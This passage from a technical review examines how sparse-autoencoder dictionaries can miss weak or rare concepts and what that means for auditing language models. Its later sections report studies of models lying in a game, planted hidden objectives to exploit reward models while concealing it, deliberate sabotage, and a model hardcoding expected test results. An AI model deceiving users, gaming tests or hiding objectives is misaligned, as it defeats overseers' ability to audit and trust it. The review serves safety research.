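A dictionary with a small residual is not necessarily better for controlling a model. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Kendiukhov (2026) tested 15 dictionaries on AION-1, a model that estimates properties of galaxies. Besides a telescope image, the model can receive a map showing where survey software detected an object. Shifting this map by 25 pixels typically changed the model's brightness estimate by 79%, with the image unchanged.

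Kendiukhov tried to restore the lost brightness by adding a vector to the activations. For each dictionary, he built the vector from the latents that responded most selectively to a correct map. These vectors recovered between 26% and 75% of the loss, with a median of 52%. A much simpler vector, the average activation with a correct map minus the average with a shifted one, recovered 64% and outperformed 13 of the 15 dictionary vectors.

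The dictionary with the best reconstruction did not recover the most brightness. It left 2.3% of the variance unexplained and recovered 54% of the brightness, while the dictionary that recovered the most left 6.7% unexplained. Changing only the random seed changed the recovery by up to 18 points, so comparisons between individual dictionaries are unreliable. The test also covers only one behaviour, in a model that does not process language.

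A latent can point in exactly the right direction and still fail to detect its concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* examined a toy network with 22 well-represented concepts. Two of the 22 best-matching latents in a well-trained SAE, and 17 in a poor one, were never active when their concepts were present. Some of these failures arose because the network stored two concepts in opposite directions. The matching procedure ignored signs, so a latent for one concept also matched the other but did not activate for it. Moving the activation against that latent's direction could still produce the second concept, so a latent can be useful for steering toward a concept even if it can't be used to monitor for it.

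### Training on the network's output

Cosine scoring and whitening change which latents an SAE activates or how it weighs different directions, but neither uses the network's output. Braun and colleagues' end-to-end SAE is trained directly on it. At each training step, the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, the rest of the network runs as usual with its weights fixed, and the SAE's weights change to bring the resulting predictions ŷ closer to the original predictions y. The loss is

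$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i$$

where φ is the weight of the L1 penalty. In the yes-or-no example, a dictionary with one latent would now represent negation instead of formality, because only negation affects the answer.

A simple approximation shows how this affects weak concepts. Suppose that an error along a concept's direction costs s times its square, where s is the output's sensitivity to that direction. With the penalty scaled as before, the loss for a concept of magnitude c and its latent's strength become

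$$s\,(c - f)^2 + 2\lambda f, \qquad f = \max\!\Big(c - \frac{\lambda}{s},\; 0\Big)$$

The cut-off is λ/s instead of λ. At λ = 0.5, a concept of magnitude 0.4 gets no latent if s = 1, but keeps a strength of 0.395 if s = 100. A concept with no effect on the output gets no latent, however strong it is.

Braun and colleagues trained end-to-end SAEs on GPT-2 Small and compared them with standard L1 SAEs. The table shows three SAEs for layer 6 that damage the model's predictions by similar amounts. The third is also trained to reproduce the activations in later layers.

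| Trained to match | Active latents per token | Latents in use | Added prediction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Output | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

For the same effect on predictions, the standard SAE needed more than twice as many active latents as either alternative. A wider dictionary or more training data did not noticeably narrow the gap. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long, because every step runs the rest of the network.

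Some of this advantage over standard L1 SAEs may not come from training on the model's output, since Gated SAEs had a similar advantage when Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained them only on activations. Braun and colleagues did not compare their method with a Gated or JumpReLU SAE.

The latents also differed. The standard SAE had separate latents for the word "by" in phrases such as "led by", "killed by" and "step-by-step". In the same region of a map of latents, the version that also matches later layers had latents that responded to "by" or "from" in many contexts. Some of the standard SAE's finer distinctions may have helped with reconstruction without affecting what the model predicted next.

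### When the output is right for the wrong reason

An end-to-end SAE can produce the right output without reproducing the network's own computation. Suppose the later layers in the yes-or-no example would also respond to a direction that real activations never use, and are ten times as sensitive to it as to negation. A latent in that direction could then produce the right answers with a tenth of the strength, so the L1 penalty would favour it over a latent for negation.

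Braun and colleagues found signs of a problem like this. SAEs trained only on the output led to large errors in the activations of every later layer, even though the final predictions were similar. They also learned quite different latents when training started from another random seed. To keep the computation closer to the original, the researchers added a penalty for errors in the later layers:

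$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y},\, y) + \phi \sum_i f_i + \frac{\beta}{K} \sum_{k} \lVert \hat{a}^{(k)} - a^{(k)} \rVert^2$$

Here a⁽ᵏ⁾ is the original activation at a later layer k, â⁽ᵏ⁾ is the activation resulting from the reconstruction, K is the number of later layers included, and β is the weight of the new term. With this term, later activations were about as accurate as with a standard SAE, and the latents were consistent across seeds. However, the term reintroduces squared error at the later layers, which the researchers acknowledge may encourage the SAE to learn less important concepts.

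Latent strengths are also harder to interpret. After the first token, the standard SAE's layer-6 reconstructions were on average 92% as long as the original activations, compared with 31% for the SAE trained on output alone and 56% for the one trained with the extra term. GPT-2 rescales activations before using them, so an SAE trained on output could reduce its L1 penalty by shrinking the reconstruction without losing much accuracy in the output.

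Lee and Heimersheim tested whether end-to-end latents have larger effects than ordinary ones. They chose latents that were inactive in a passage, added their directions to the activations, and measured how much GPT-2's predictions changed. The SAEs they compared each had about 30 active latents per token. Latents trained only on the output had the smallest effect. Latents trained to match later layers as well had less effect than ordinary latents when the change to the activations was small, and a similar effect when it was large.

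Lee and Heimersheim suggest that end-to-end directions are spread too evenly through the space, so fewer of them align with the directions found in real activations. Olmo and colleagues describe the hypothesis somewhat differently, as the SAE using regions outside the usual range of activations. Under either explanation, a latent could help reproduce the output without representing a concept that the network uses.

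The test is limited because it adds each latent in contexts where it is normally inactive. A latent for negation might have a large effect on questions and none on a recipe. Comparing SAEs with the same number of active latents may also be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs then preserve more of the model's performance.

### Choosing latents by strength and estimated effect

Olmo and colleagues keep squared error as the loss but change which latents can be active. Their Gradient SAE is a modified TopK SAE. If zᵢ is a latent's strength before selection and dᵢ is its direction, the SAE keeps the k latents with the highest scores

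$$s_i = z_i \big(1 + \beta\, \lvert d_i \cdot g \rvert\big)$$

where β sets how much the estimated effect counts. The product zᵢ|dᵢ · g| estimates how much the prediction loss would change if the latent were switched off. Selected latents keep their original strength zᵢ, and only they contribute to the reconstruction and learn from its error.

With β = 0, this is an ordinary TopK SAE, so a latent of strength 10 always ranks above one of strength 1. If the stronger latent has no estimated effect, the weaker one ranks higher when its β|dᵢ · g| is greater than 9. Olmo and colleagues measured |dᵢ · g| for groups of latents in GPT-2 and found averages of 2–3 × 10⁻⁵. They set β to 10⁵, so the ranking multiplied a typical latent's strength by three to four, and by more for latents with above-average estimated effects.

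The Gradient SAE's main gain was in steering. Each latent's direction points towards certain words in the model's vocabulary, and Olmo and colleagues measured how much adding the direction raised the probability of those words. The average increase was more than five times as large for Gradient SAE latents as for ordinary TopK latents, while other words gained less probability. The strongest latents in both dictionaries had similar effects, but the Gradient SAE's average was higher because fewer of its latents did almost nothing.

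The Gradient SAE's reconstruction error was about the same as TopK's, and replacing activations with its reconstructions increased the prediction loss slightly less. With 32 active latents, 34% of the Gradient SAE's latents were dead, compared with 43% for TopK. Three raters who didn't know which dictionary each latent came from found the two kinds about equally interpretable.

The steering test measures direct influence on particular words, so it provides little evidence about more abstract concepts. Latents in the Gradient SAE were also more tightly clustered around influential directions. A dictionary could score well by having many similar latents for a few influential concepts while missing others.

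### Why gradients can underestimate an effect

A gradient describes only very small changes, but removing a concept can be a large one. In the yes-or-no example, suppose the model correctly answers "no" with 98% probability to a question containing a negation. Based on the gradient of the prediction loss along the negation direction, the estimated change in loss from removing the concept is 8 × 0.018, or about 0.14. Removing it turns the answer into "yes" and raises the loss by 4, about 28 times as much. The estimate is poor because the model is so confident that a slight change hardly affects its answer.

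Similarly, small changes to GPT-2's real activations have little effect on its output until they reach a certain size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) describes these plateaus as characteristic of activations that the model itself produces. Artificial activations assembled from SAE latents did not have these plateaus. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that gradients on a plateau may give little information about the effects of larger changes, and they know of no efficient way to correct for this.

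Gradients can still be useful for ranking latents. Sarkar and Deka compared gradient estimates with exact activation patching for 1,000 latents and found a rank correlation of 0.84 overall and above 0.95 among the highest-scoring 5%. However, latents whose effects a gradient badly underestimates would not be in that top group, so the higher correlation is little evidence that gradients rank them accurately.

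Another drawback of using the gradient of the prediction loss is that it depends on the actual next token, so a Gradient SAE may activate different latents for the same activation if the text continues differently.

### Keeping the most influential latents

Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, use estimated effects only after training, to decide which latents to carry over to the next SAE. Their method repeats the following steps:

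1. Train a Matryoshka SAE.
2. On many tokens, multiply the strength of each latent in the smallest of its nested sets by the gradient along that latent's direction. The latent's score is the 99th percentile of the absolute values.
3. Keep the smallest group of latents whose scores add up to 90% of the total.
4. Start a new SAE in which the encoder directions of these latents are fixed and everything else is random, then train it.

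The researchers ran seven cycles on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents and kept the 197 latents selected in both of the last two cycles. SAEs built around this core had less absorption than ordinary Matryoshka SAEs and did better on a test of changing one attribute, such as a city's country, without changing others. But automated interpretability scores fell sharply in the sparsest SAEs. As a control, the researchers used a core of 197 random encoder directions, which soon fell out of use during training.

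The method can only keep latents that an SAE has already learned, which limits its use as a remedy for missing concepts. Each cycle produces new candidates, but these are trained on squared error, so a concept that never gets a latent is never scored. The scoring formula also excludes rare concepts. If a latent is active on fewer than 1% of tokens, the 99th percentile of its values across all tokens is zero, even if it completely determines the output when active.

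### Effects that occur only in rare situations

End-to-end training removes the disadvantage of weak concepts but still gives little weight to rare ones, because it averages the loss over its training text. In the yes-or-no example, omitting negation produces an average KL divergence of about 0.6. Omitting forbidden requests, which occur once in 10,000 questions, produces an average of about 0.0002 in a dictionary that already represents negation. Omitting negation therefore adds about 3,000 times as much to the loss, compared with 2,500 times as much under squared error.

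However, unlike with squared error, a latent for forbidden requests now reduces the loss more than one for formality or Welsh, which have no effect on the answer. An SAE with enough latents and examples could therefore learn such a latent, and training on text with more forbidden requests would help.

A test by Sarkar and Deka shows how much the choice of text can matter. They used 56 latents in Pythia-70M that Marks and co-workers had identified as important for subject–verb agreement. When Sarkar and Deka computed scores on sentences written for that task, 55 of the 56 were among the top 5% of latents. On ordinary text, their method found only 4% of them. Subject–verb agreement is common, but it matters for only some of the words in a passage, and the scores are averaged over all of them.

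### Whether any method has recovered a missing concept

None of these studies takes a specific concept that an ordinary SAE missed and shows that training on effects recovers it. Braun and colleagues' clearest example is a direction that their method dropped because it had little effect. Olmo and colleagues compared latents for the concept "AI", which both dictionaries had, and found that the Gradient SAE's latent was better for steering. Kassem and colleagues' Delta-Crosscoder found traits that standard crosscoders missed, but it learned them from differences between two models' activations rather than from effects on the output.

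The missing subject names in GPT-2 would be a good test case for end-to-end SAEs. In L10H0's queries, both names affect the answer about equally, so training an end-to-end SAE on those queries should not strongly favour one role over the other. If the SAE learned latents for both roles, that would support the idea that the ordinary SAE missed the subjects because its training doesn't account for causal effect. If it still lacked subject latents, a more likely cause would be something both kinds of SAE share, such as the pressure to use few latents or the difficulty of separating so many overlapping vectors.

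## What this means for finding safety-relevant concepts

Someone auditing a language model before release may want to know whether it represents deceiving the user, or recognising that it is being tested. A dictionary seems to offer a list to check, but the list could omit the very concept that matters. The worry rests on three premises:

1. Some safety-relevant concepts are weak or rare in the activations.
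2. Dictionaries leave such concepts out.
3. Auditors treat a missing latent as evidence that the model lacks the concept.

If all three premises hold, an audit could wrongly conclude that a dangerous model is safe. The GPT-2 results and the toy models make the second premise plausible, but they concern names and artificial vectors rather than safety-relevant concepts.

### How weak or rare these concepts are

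At least some safety-relevant concepts are strong and common enough to get latents. Templeton and colleagues found latents in Claude 3 Sonnet related to deception, power-seeking, sycophancy and security vulnerabilities in code, and changing the strength of these latents changed the model's output. They warned against reading too much into these results, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things.

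Web text contains many stories and news reports about deception, but few examples of a model misleading its own user. This gives us good reason to expect some safety-relevant concepts to be rare in the training data of an SAE trained on web text. We have much less reason to expect them to have low magnitude, since none of the studies below measured the magnitude of a safety-relevant concept.

### Probing for harmful intent

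The most direct evidence on the second premise comes from a 2025 Google DeepMind study, in which Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect users with harmful intentions. They used layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The training data combined harmful requests with ordinary instructions, and the researchers modified some of these prompts. Jailbreaks, texts meant to get a model to comply with a forbidden request, made harmful prompts harder to recognise. Other changes made harmful-looking prompts innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained.

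The researchers trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. The test prompts included jailbreaks and benign changes that the probes had not seen in training. The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

An ordinary linear probe on the activations scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent did much worse. Probes that combined 5 to 20 latents fitted the training data well but did not transfer as well to the new prompts. This surprised the researchers, who had expected a probe with few inputs to be less likely to learn accidental differences between the two sets of training prompts.

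They also trained probes on the SAE's whole reconstruction, which removes the limit on the number of latents. This lowered the score by less than 0.003 on familiar prompts, but by 0.048, to about 0.95, on the new ones. Probes on the raw activation therefore misordered at most about one pair of prompts in 1,000, while probes on the reconstruction misordered about one in 20. Some information that helped the probe generalise was missing from the reconstruction or had become harder to use.

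Samuel Marks, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, objected to drawing conclusions about SAEs from the probes that used few latents. Marks argued that even a perfect dictionary might not make such probes generalise better than ordinary ones, so the experiment mainly tests whether classifiers benefit from using few concepts. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a large gap still implies that the SAEs failed to find the right concepts. But Marks's objection does not explain the result for the reconstruction, because a perfect reconstruction would equal the activation and give the same score.

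### Whether low magnitude was the cause

Smith and colleagues list four possible explanations for the weaker transfer:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.
- The SAE may have learned the relevant concepts imprecisely.
- Some of the relevant directions may be missing from the dictionary.
- Latents for misleading cues may be as useful on the training data as latents for the real ones.

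They suspect a mixture. Only the missing directions could be cases of a sparsity penalty hiding a weak but causally important concept, and a direction can also be missing because its concept is rare rather than weak.

Their attempts to improve the SAE provide some evidence on whether rarity explains its gap with the ordinary probe. The original SAE was trained on little real chat, and fine-tuning it on conversations closed about half of the gap. Fine-tuning changed the dictionary but not Gemma, so the concept's magnitude on any given prompt stayed the same. That half of the gap must therefore have depended on the SAE's training, and the frequency of chat-related concepts in the training data is an obvious candidate for the cause. But adding the probe's own training prompts to the fine-tuning data made no significant difference, so rarity may not explain the other half.

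An L1 penalty cannot be responsible, because these were JumpReLU SAEs. But they still have a cut-off, so the concept's low magnitude remains a possible explanation. The researchers did not test this by probing the residual or varying the concept's magnitude.

The team lowered the priority of basic research on SAEs, citing this result and negative results from other groups. It still found SAEs useful for checking data. For example, one of the best latents at separating harmful from harmless prompts turned out to detect question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before the final comparison, which probably helped the ordinary probe too.

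### Probes on 113 datasets

Harmful intent could have been an unlucky choice of task. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), using 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and gave the SAE probes up to 128 latents.

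The researchers tested whether SAE probes would help someone who already had five standard methods. For each task, they chose the method that did best on validation data and then scored it on separate test data. Adding SAE probes to the options changed the choice in 14 tasks but slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes also didn't improve the average score when training examples were scarce, one answer was much more common than the other, or some labels were wrong.

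A latent can seem right and still miss its concept. One latent for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 on English prompts but 0.64 when the researchers translated the test prompts into French. It was inactive on the French phrase. An auditor who checked it only on English text would have had no reason to doubt it.

The study did not examine magnitude either, but two of its results bear on the sparsity penalty. First, SAEs with more active latents gave better probes. Tight sparsity would cause this if it removes useful information, but mixing of correlated concepts could produce the same pattern. Second, the researchers compared eight SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B, from the original L1 version to TopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant. If the L1 penalty were the main reason for the gap, the designs without it should have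 shown a clearer improvement.

The benchmark itself seems sound. Chanin (2026) audited SAE quality measures in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and found a version of this benchmark to be the most reliable. Its scores varied by only about 0.2% when he repeated the test on the same SAE. It was still poor at distinguishing variants of a single design, so it could miss small improvements.

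A dictionary may also retain a concept even when no single latent identifies it well. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on artificial sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. The full set of latents kept almost all the information about these properties, but the benefit of adding latents levelled off only at ten or more per property. Supervised probes identified the properties much better than single latents did, and the researchers recommend supervised methods when the target concept is known in advance.

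### Latents labelled "deception"

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal" are active when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which the model secretly leads one faction and wins more easily by denying it. All 38 models lied at least once. In a Gemma model, most of the latents with deception-related labels stayed inactive during the lies, though one labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active.

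The researchers then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by raising or lowering more than 100 latents whose labels mentioned deception or something similar. None of these changes stopped the lying, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop the model from mentioning bananas. The researchers suggest that the automatic labels were wrong or that lying depends on computation spread over many latents. They did not test whether low magnitude explains the failure. The study is small, with 2 to 30 games per model, and they call it preliminary.

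A label such as "deception and betrayal" comes from the text that activates a latent most strongly, and much of that text presumably describes other people's deception. The latent may detect that topic well, in which case its failure to activate when the model lies would show only that the label was too broad.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) gives evidence that SAEs preserve information about lying. It compares probes on Gemma-2-27B's activations with probes on the latents of an SAE with 131,072 latents, using four kinds of lie. In one, the model tries to convince the user of something false about itself. In another, it denies knowing the user's gender. The other two concern hazardous subjects, where the model either picks an answer it believes is wrong or denies knowledge it has.

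For each of two probes, the table gives the AUROC for the activation first and for the latents second. The researchers trained the transfer probe on a separate collection of lies. They trained the other on half of the dataset they tested it on, using activations recorded after they had asked the model whether its last response was deceptive and supplied the answer "No".

| Kind of lie | Transfer probe | Probe trained on the same kind of lie |
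|---|---|---|
| False claim about itself | 0.67 / 0.67 | 0.92 / 0.92 |
| Denies knowing the user's gender | 0.51 / 0.46 | 0.77 / 0.78 |
| Deliberately wrong answer | 0.48 / 0.48 | 0.61 / 0.61 |
| Denies hazardous knowledge | 0.35 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.76 |

Most of the transfer results are near or below chance with either input, so they provide little evidence about the dictionary. In the last column, however, the latents matched the activations to within 0.03 on every kind of lie, so this SAE kept nearly all the information the probe could use. This is evidence against the second premise for these lies at this layer. It does not show that any single latent represents lying, because the probe could combine all the latents.

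### What auditors do with a dictionary

A missing latent is weaker evidence that a model lacks a concept when the dictionary is less complete. Suppose a dictionary covers 60% of safety-relevant concepts, as the largest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary did for London boroughs, and never has a latent for a concept the model lacks. An auditor who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the model has a dangerous concept should lower that estimate to about 29% after finding no latent for it. Coverage of rare or weak concepts is probably lower, which would make a missing latent even less informative.

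Researchers have used auditing games to test how useful dictionaries are in practice. In these games, one group plants a problem in a model and another tries to find it. In a game that Anthropic ran in 2025, the model's hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which score a language model's responses during training. According to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), three of four teams discovered the objective.

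The game did not test whether an ordinary dictionary would contain the relevant concept. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* that the SAE in the original game had been trained on the synthetic documents used to plant the objective. That made the relevant concepts much more common in its training data than in web text. Marks, who worked on the game, points out that semantic search, which finds training documents by meaning, was a good alternative to SAEs.

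The replication trained Llama 3.3 70B on documents describing about 50 supposed reward-model biases, such as a preference for recommending films or for adding unnecessary decimal places. It then trained the model to exploit the biases and to hide that it was doing so, after which the model almost never confessed under automated questioning. The replication examined the model with an existing SAE that had not been trained on these documents. One of the 20 strongest latents at the start of the model's responses was active when the model exploited many different biases.

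In the original Llama model, that latent responded mainly to chemistry and other technical content, so an auditor who searched the labels for "reward" or "manipulation" would probably have missed it. The replication shows that a dictionary can be useful even without a properly labelled latent for the problem, but finding the latent depends on looking at the right text. Restricting the search to the 20 strongest latents would also exclude a weakly active one. The replication did not include a game, so it is unknown whether the latent would have led a team to the hidden objective.

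*AuditBench* covers more cases, with 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that each have one of 14 planted behaviours, such as a secret preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool, which generated and ran many text-completion prompts. SAEs provided little benefit for any type of model.

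SAEs did help in individual cases. With one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, they raised the agent's success from 1 run in 16 to 8 in 16, because latents about AI governance prompted it to ask about policy. Several other tools did better, with 14 or 15 successes. Another model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE provided a useful clue by pointing to competitive programming, but the agent failed to interpret it, asked only general questions and missed the behaviour.

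The SAE tool in *AuditBench* recorded activations on 50 general prompts and kept the 50 strongest latents at each token. A concept that appears only weakly or only in special situations could be missing from the results even if the dictionary had a latent for it. Low success with this tool therefore cannot show that the dictionary lacked the relevant concepts.

Laboratories also use interpretability tools in real audits. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that solved the original auditing game in 13% of attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the findings of many parallel runs. The agent needed interpretability tools and semantic search to succeed, although Anthropic had also used this game to develop it. Anthropic then used its agents in the audit of Claude Opus 4. But the example it cites from the Claude 4 system card, the report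 published with the model, is a tendency for conversations to drift towards "spiritual bliss". A different agent found this by holding hundreds of conversations, so it is not evidence for SAEs.

The third premise seems too strong as a description of current practice. Anthropic's audits combine several methods, and some succeed without a dictionary. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor about 2,100 automatically generated transcripts from five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic. The auditor identified all five correctly within two hours. The automated summaries and scores alone would have exposed only one saboteur.

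But those saboteurs made no attempt to hide. A model that behaves well whenever it suspects a test would leave less evidence in its transcripts. Auditors would have to rely more on its internal states, so gaps in the dictionary would matter more.

### Testing for a weak but decisive concept

None of these studies planted a safety-relevant concept of known low magnitude and checked whether a dictionary found it. The auditing games planted behaviours without controlling how strongly the model represented them. Chanin used artificial activations with 16,384 known concepts and assumed that the 12,288 rarest would fall outside a dictionary of 4,096 latents. But the concepts were ordered by frequency rather than magnitude, and none of them controlled a model's behaviour. The closest experiment is the one on GPT-2, in which weakening the indirect objects brought back latents for the subjects.

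A suitable test would not require retraining the language model. Let u be the unit direction of a concept that affects the output, and let s be a scaling factor. Researchers could train an SAE on rescaled activations

$$y = x + (s - 1)(u \cdot x)\,u$$

and undo the rescaling before passing activations to the next layer. The language model would behave exactly as before, and the concept would be just as common and have the same causal effect, but its magnitude would be s times as large. In the yes-or-no example, s = 0.1 would reduce the magnitude of negation from 1 to 0.1. The later layers would in effect compute 4 − 80c instead of 4 − 8c, so every answer would stay the same.

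Researchers could train SAEs at several values of s to find the magnitude at which the SAE no longer learns a latent for the concept. They could also start with a failure such as the one for harmful intent and set s above 1. If a latent then appeared, low magnitude would be a likely cause of the failure. But rescaling also affects every other concept that overlaps with u, so the experiment would need controls with other directions.

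### Checking for a known concept

An auditor who already has a concept in mind can check whether a dictionary has lost it. The check needs labelled examples, including some from a different source than the training examples, and has four steps:

1. Train one linear probe on the raw activation, another on the reconstruction and another on the residual.
2. Find the single latent that best detects the concept.
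3. Measure how much of the concept's signal is in the reconstruction and how much is in the residual.
4. Ablate the concept's direction and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

The scores from the first two steps suggest different explanations:

| Raw activation | Reconstruction | Residual | Best latent | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | near chance | high | poor | the dictionary has lost the concept |
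| high | high | near chance | poor | several latents share the concept |
| high | high | high | good or poor | the signal is split between the two |
| near chance | near chance | near chance | poor | no linear signal here, or unsuitable examples |

The third step is necessary because probe scores do not measure the strength of a signal. For example, an L1 SAE with λ = 0.5 reconstructs a concept of magnitude 10 as 9.5 and leaves 0.5 in the residual. If nothing else varies along that direction, a probe could detect the concept perfectly in the residual, even though the dictionary represents it well.

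To measure the shares, take the direction w of the probe trained on raw activations. Let Δx be the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and let Δx̂ and Δr be the same differences for the reconstruction and the residual. Since each activation is the sum of its reconstruction and its residual,

$$w \cdot \Delta x = w \cdot \Delta\hat{x} + w \cdot \Delta r$$

In the L1 example, the reconstruction has 95% of the signal and the residual has the other 5%. In the yes-or-no example with a latent for formality alone, the residual has all of the signal for negation.

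The fourth step is necessary because the model may not use what the probe detects. The auditor applies mean ablation to the concept's direction on inputs where the concept should matter, and removes other directions of similar size as a control. If the behaviour changes more than in the control, the auditor can run the model on the reconstruction alone and then add back only the residual's component along the concept's direction. In the yes-or-no example, the reconstruction leaves the model undecided, and adding back that component restores the right answers. Such a result would show that the dictionary lost something the model uses.

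Even a complete check does not show why the concept is missing. A rare concept and a weak one can produce the same scores, and distinguishing them requires an experiment that changes frequency or magnitude.

### Concepts that nobody has labelled

The check works only for concepts that someone has thought of and can label, because choosing w requires labels. An auditor could search the residual for unknown concepts by training another dictionary on it, as Engels and colleagues did, but that dictionary would also favour the directions that most reduce the squared error.

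Labels for one form of a concept may not cover other forms. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes trained on other kinds of lies on the language model Mistral Small 3.1's denials of hazardous knowledge. Most scored between 0.12 and 0.19, ranking honest answers as more deceptive than lies, while a probe trained on this kind of lie scored about 0.95. An auditor who had labels only for the other kinds could have concluded that the model was honest.

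Some concepts are hard to label even when auditors know what they are looking for. Marks gives the example of a model that reports what it thinks is true and one that reports what the human thinks is true. Both give the same answer whenever the human is right, so labels from those cases can't distinguish them. He believes most of interpretability's value lies in problems like this and attributes only about 35% to discovering unexpected problems. Another commenter in the same discussion doubted that such problems would arise often if developers tried hard enough to collect data that distinguishes the two kinds of model.

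An unsupervised dictionary can help because it does not depend on labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that was active on ungrammatical sentences in a dataset where about a quarter of the grammar labels appeared to be wrong. On the wrongly labelled sentences, the latent did much better than an ordinary probe trained on the dataset's labels. Dictionaries are therefore useful for suggesting what to investigate, as long as auditors do not treat them as complete.

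### Reading neurons without a dictionary

Another way to avoid the dictionary's omissions is to examine the model's own neurons. In late 2026, Cammarata, and Shone and Dunlap at Anthropic, found that most neurons in the MLP layers they studied were less muddled than researchers had assumed. An MLP layer's output is, apart from a constant, an exact sum over its neurons:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j a_j\, v_j$$

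where aⱼ is a neuron's activity and vⱼ is the fixed vector it adds when active. The sum has no residual. No sparsity penalty decides which neurons exist, so a neuron that adds only a short vector is still on the list, and an auditor can ablate it to measure its effect.

This works only for computation in MLP neurons. Attention heads also write to the residual stream, and in GPT-2 they carried the subject names to the query, where the SAEs failed to find them. A list of the neurons at that point in the model would not have included the names as separate entries.

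A concept can also be spread over many neurons that each have little effect, which may be why ablating the French-detecting neuron hardly affected the larger of the two models that Gurnee and co-workers studied. Someone still has to work out what each neuron does, usually from the texts on which it is most active. If a neuron matters only in a rare situation, those texts may not include that situation. An auditor who looks only at the most active neurons for each token will also overlook the weakly active ones.
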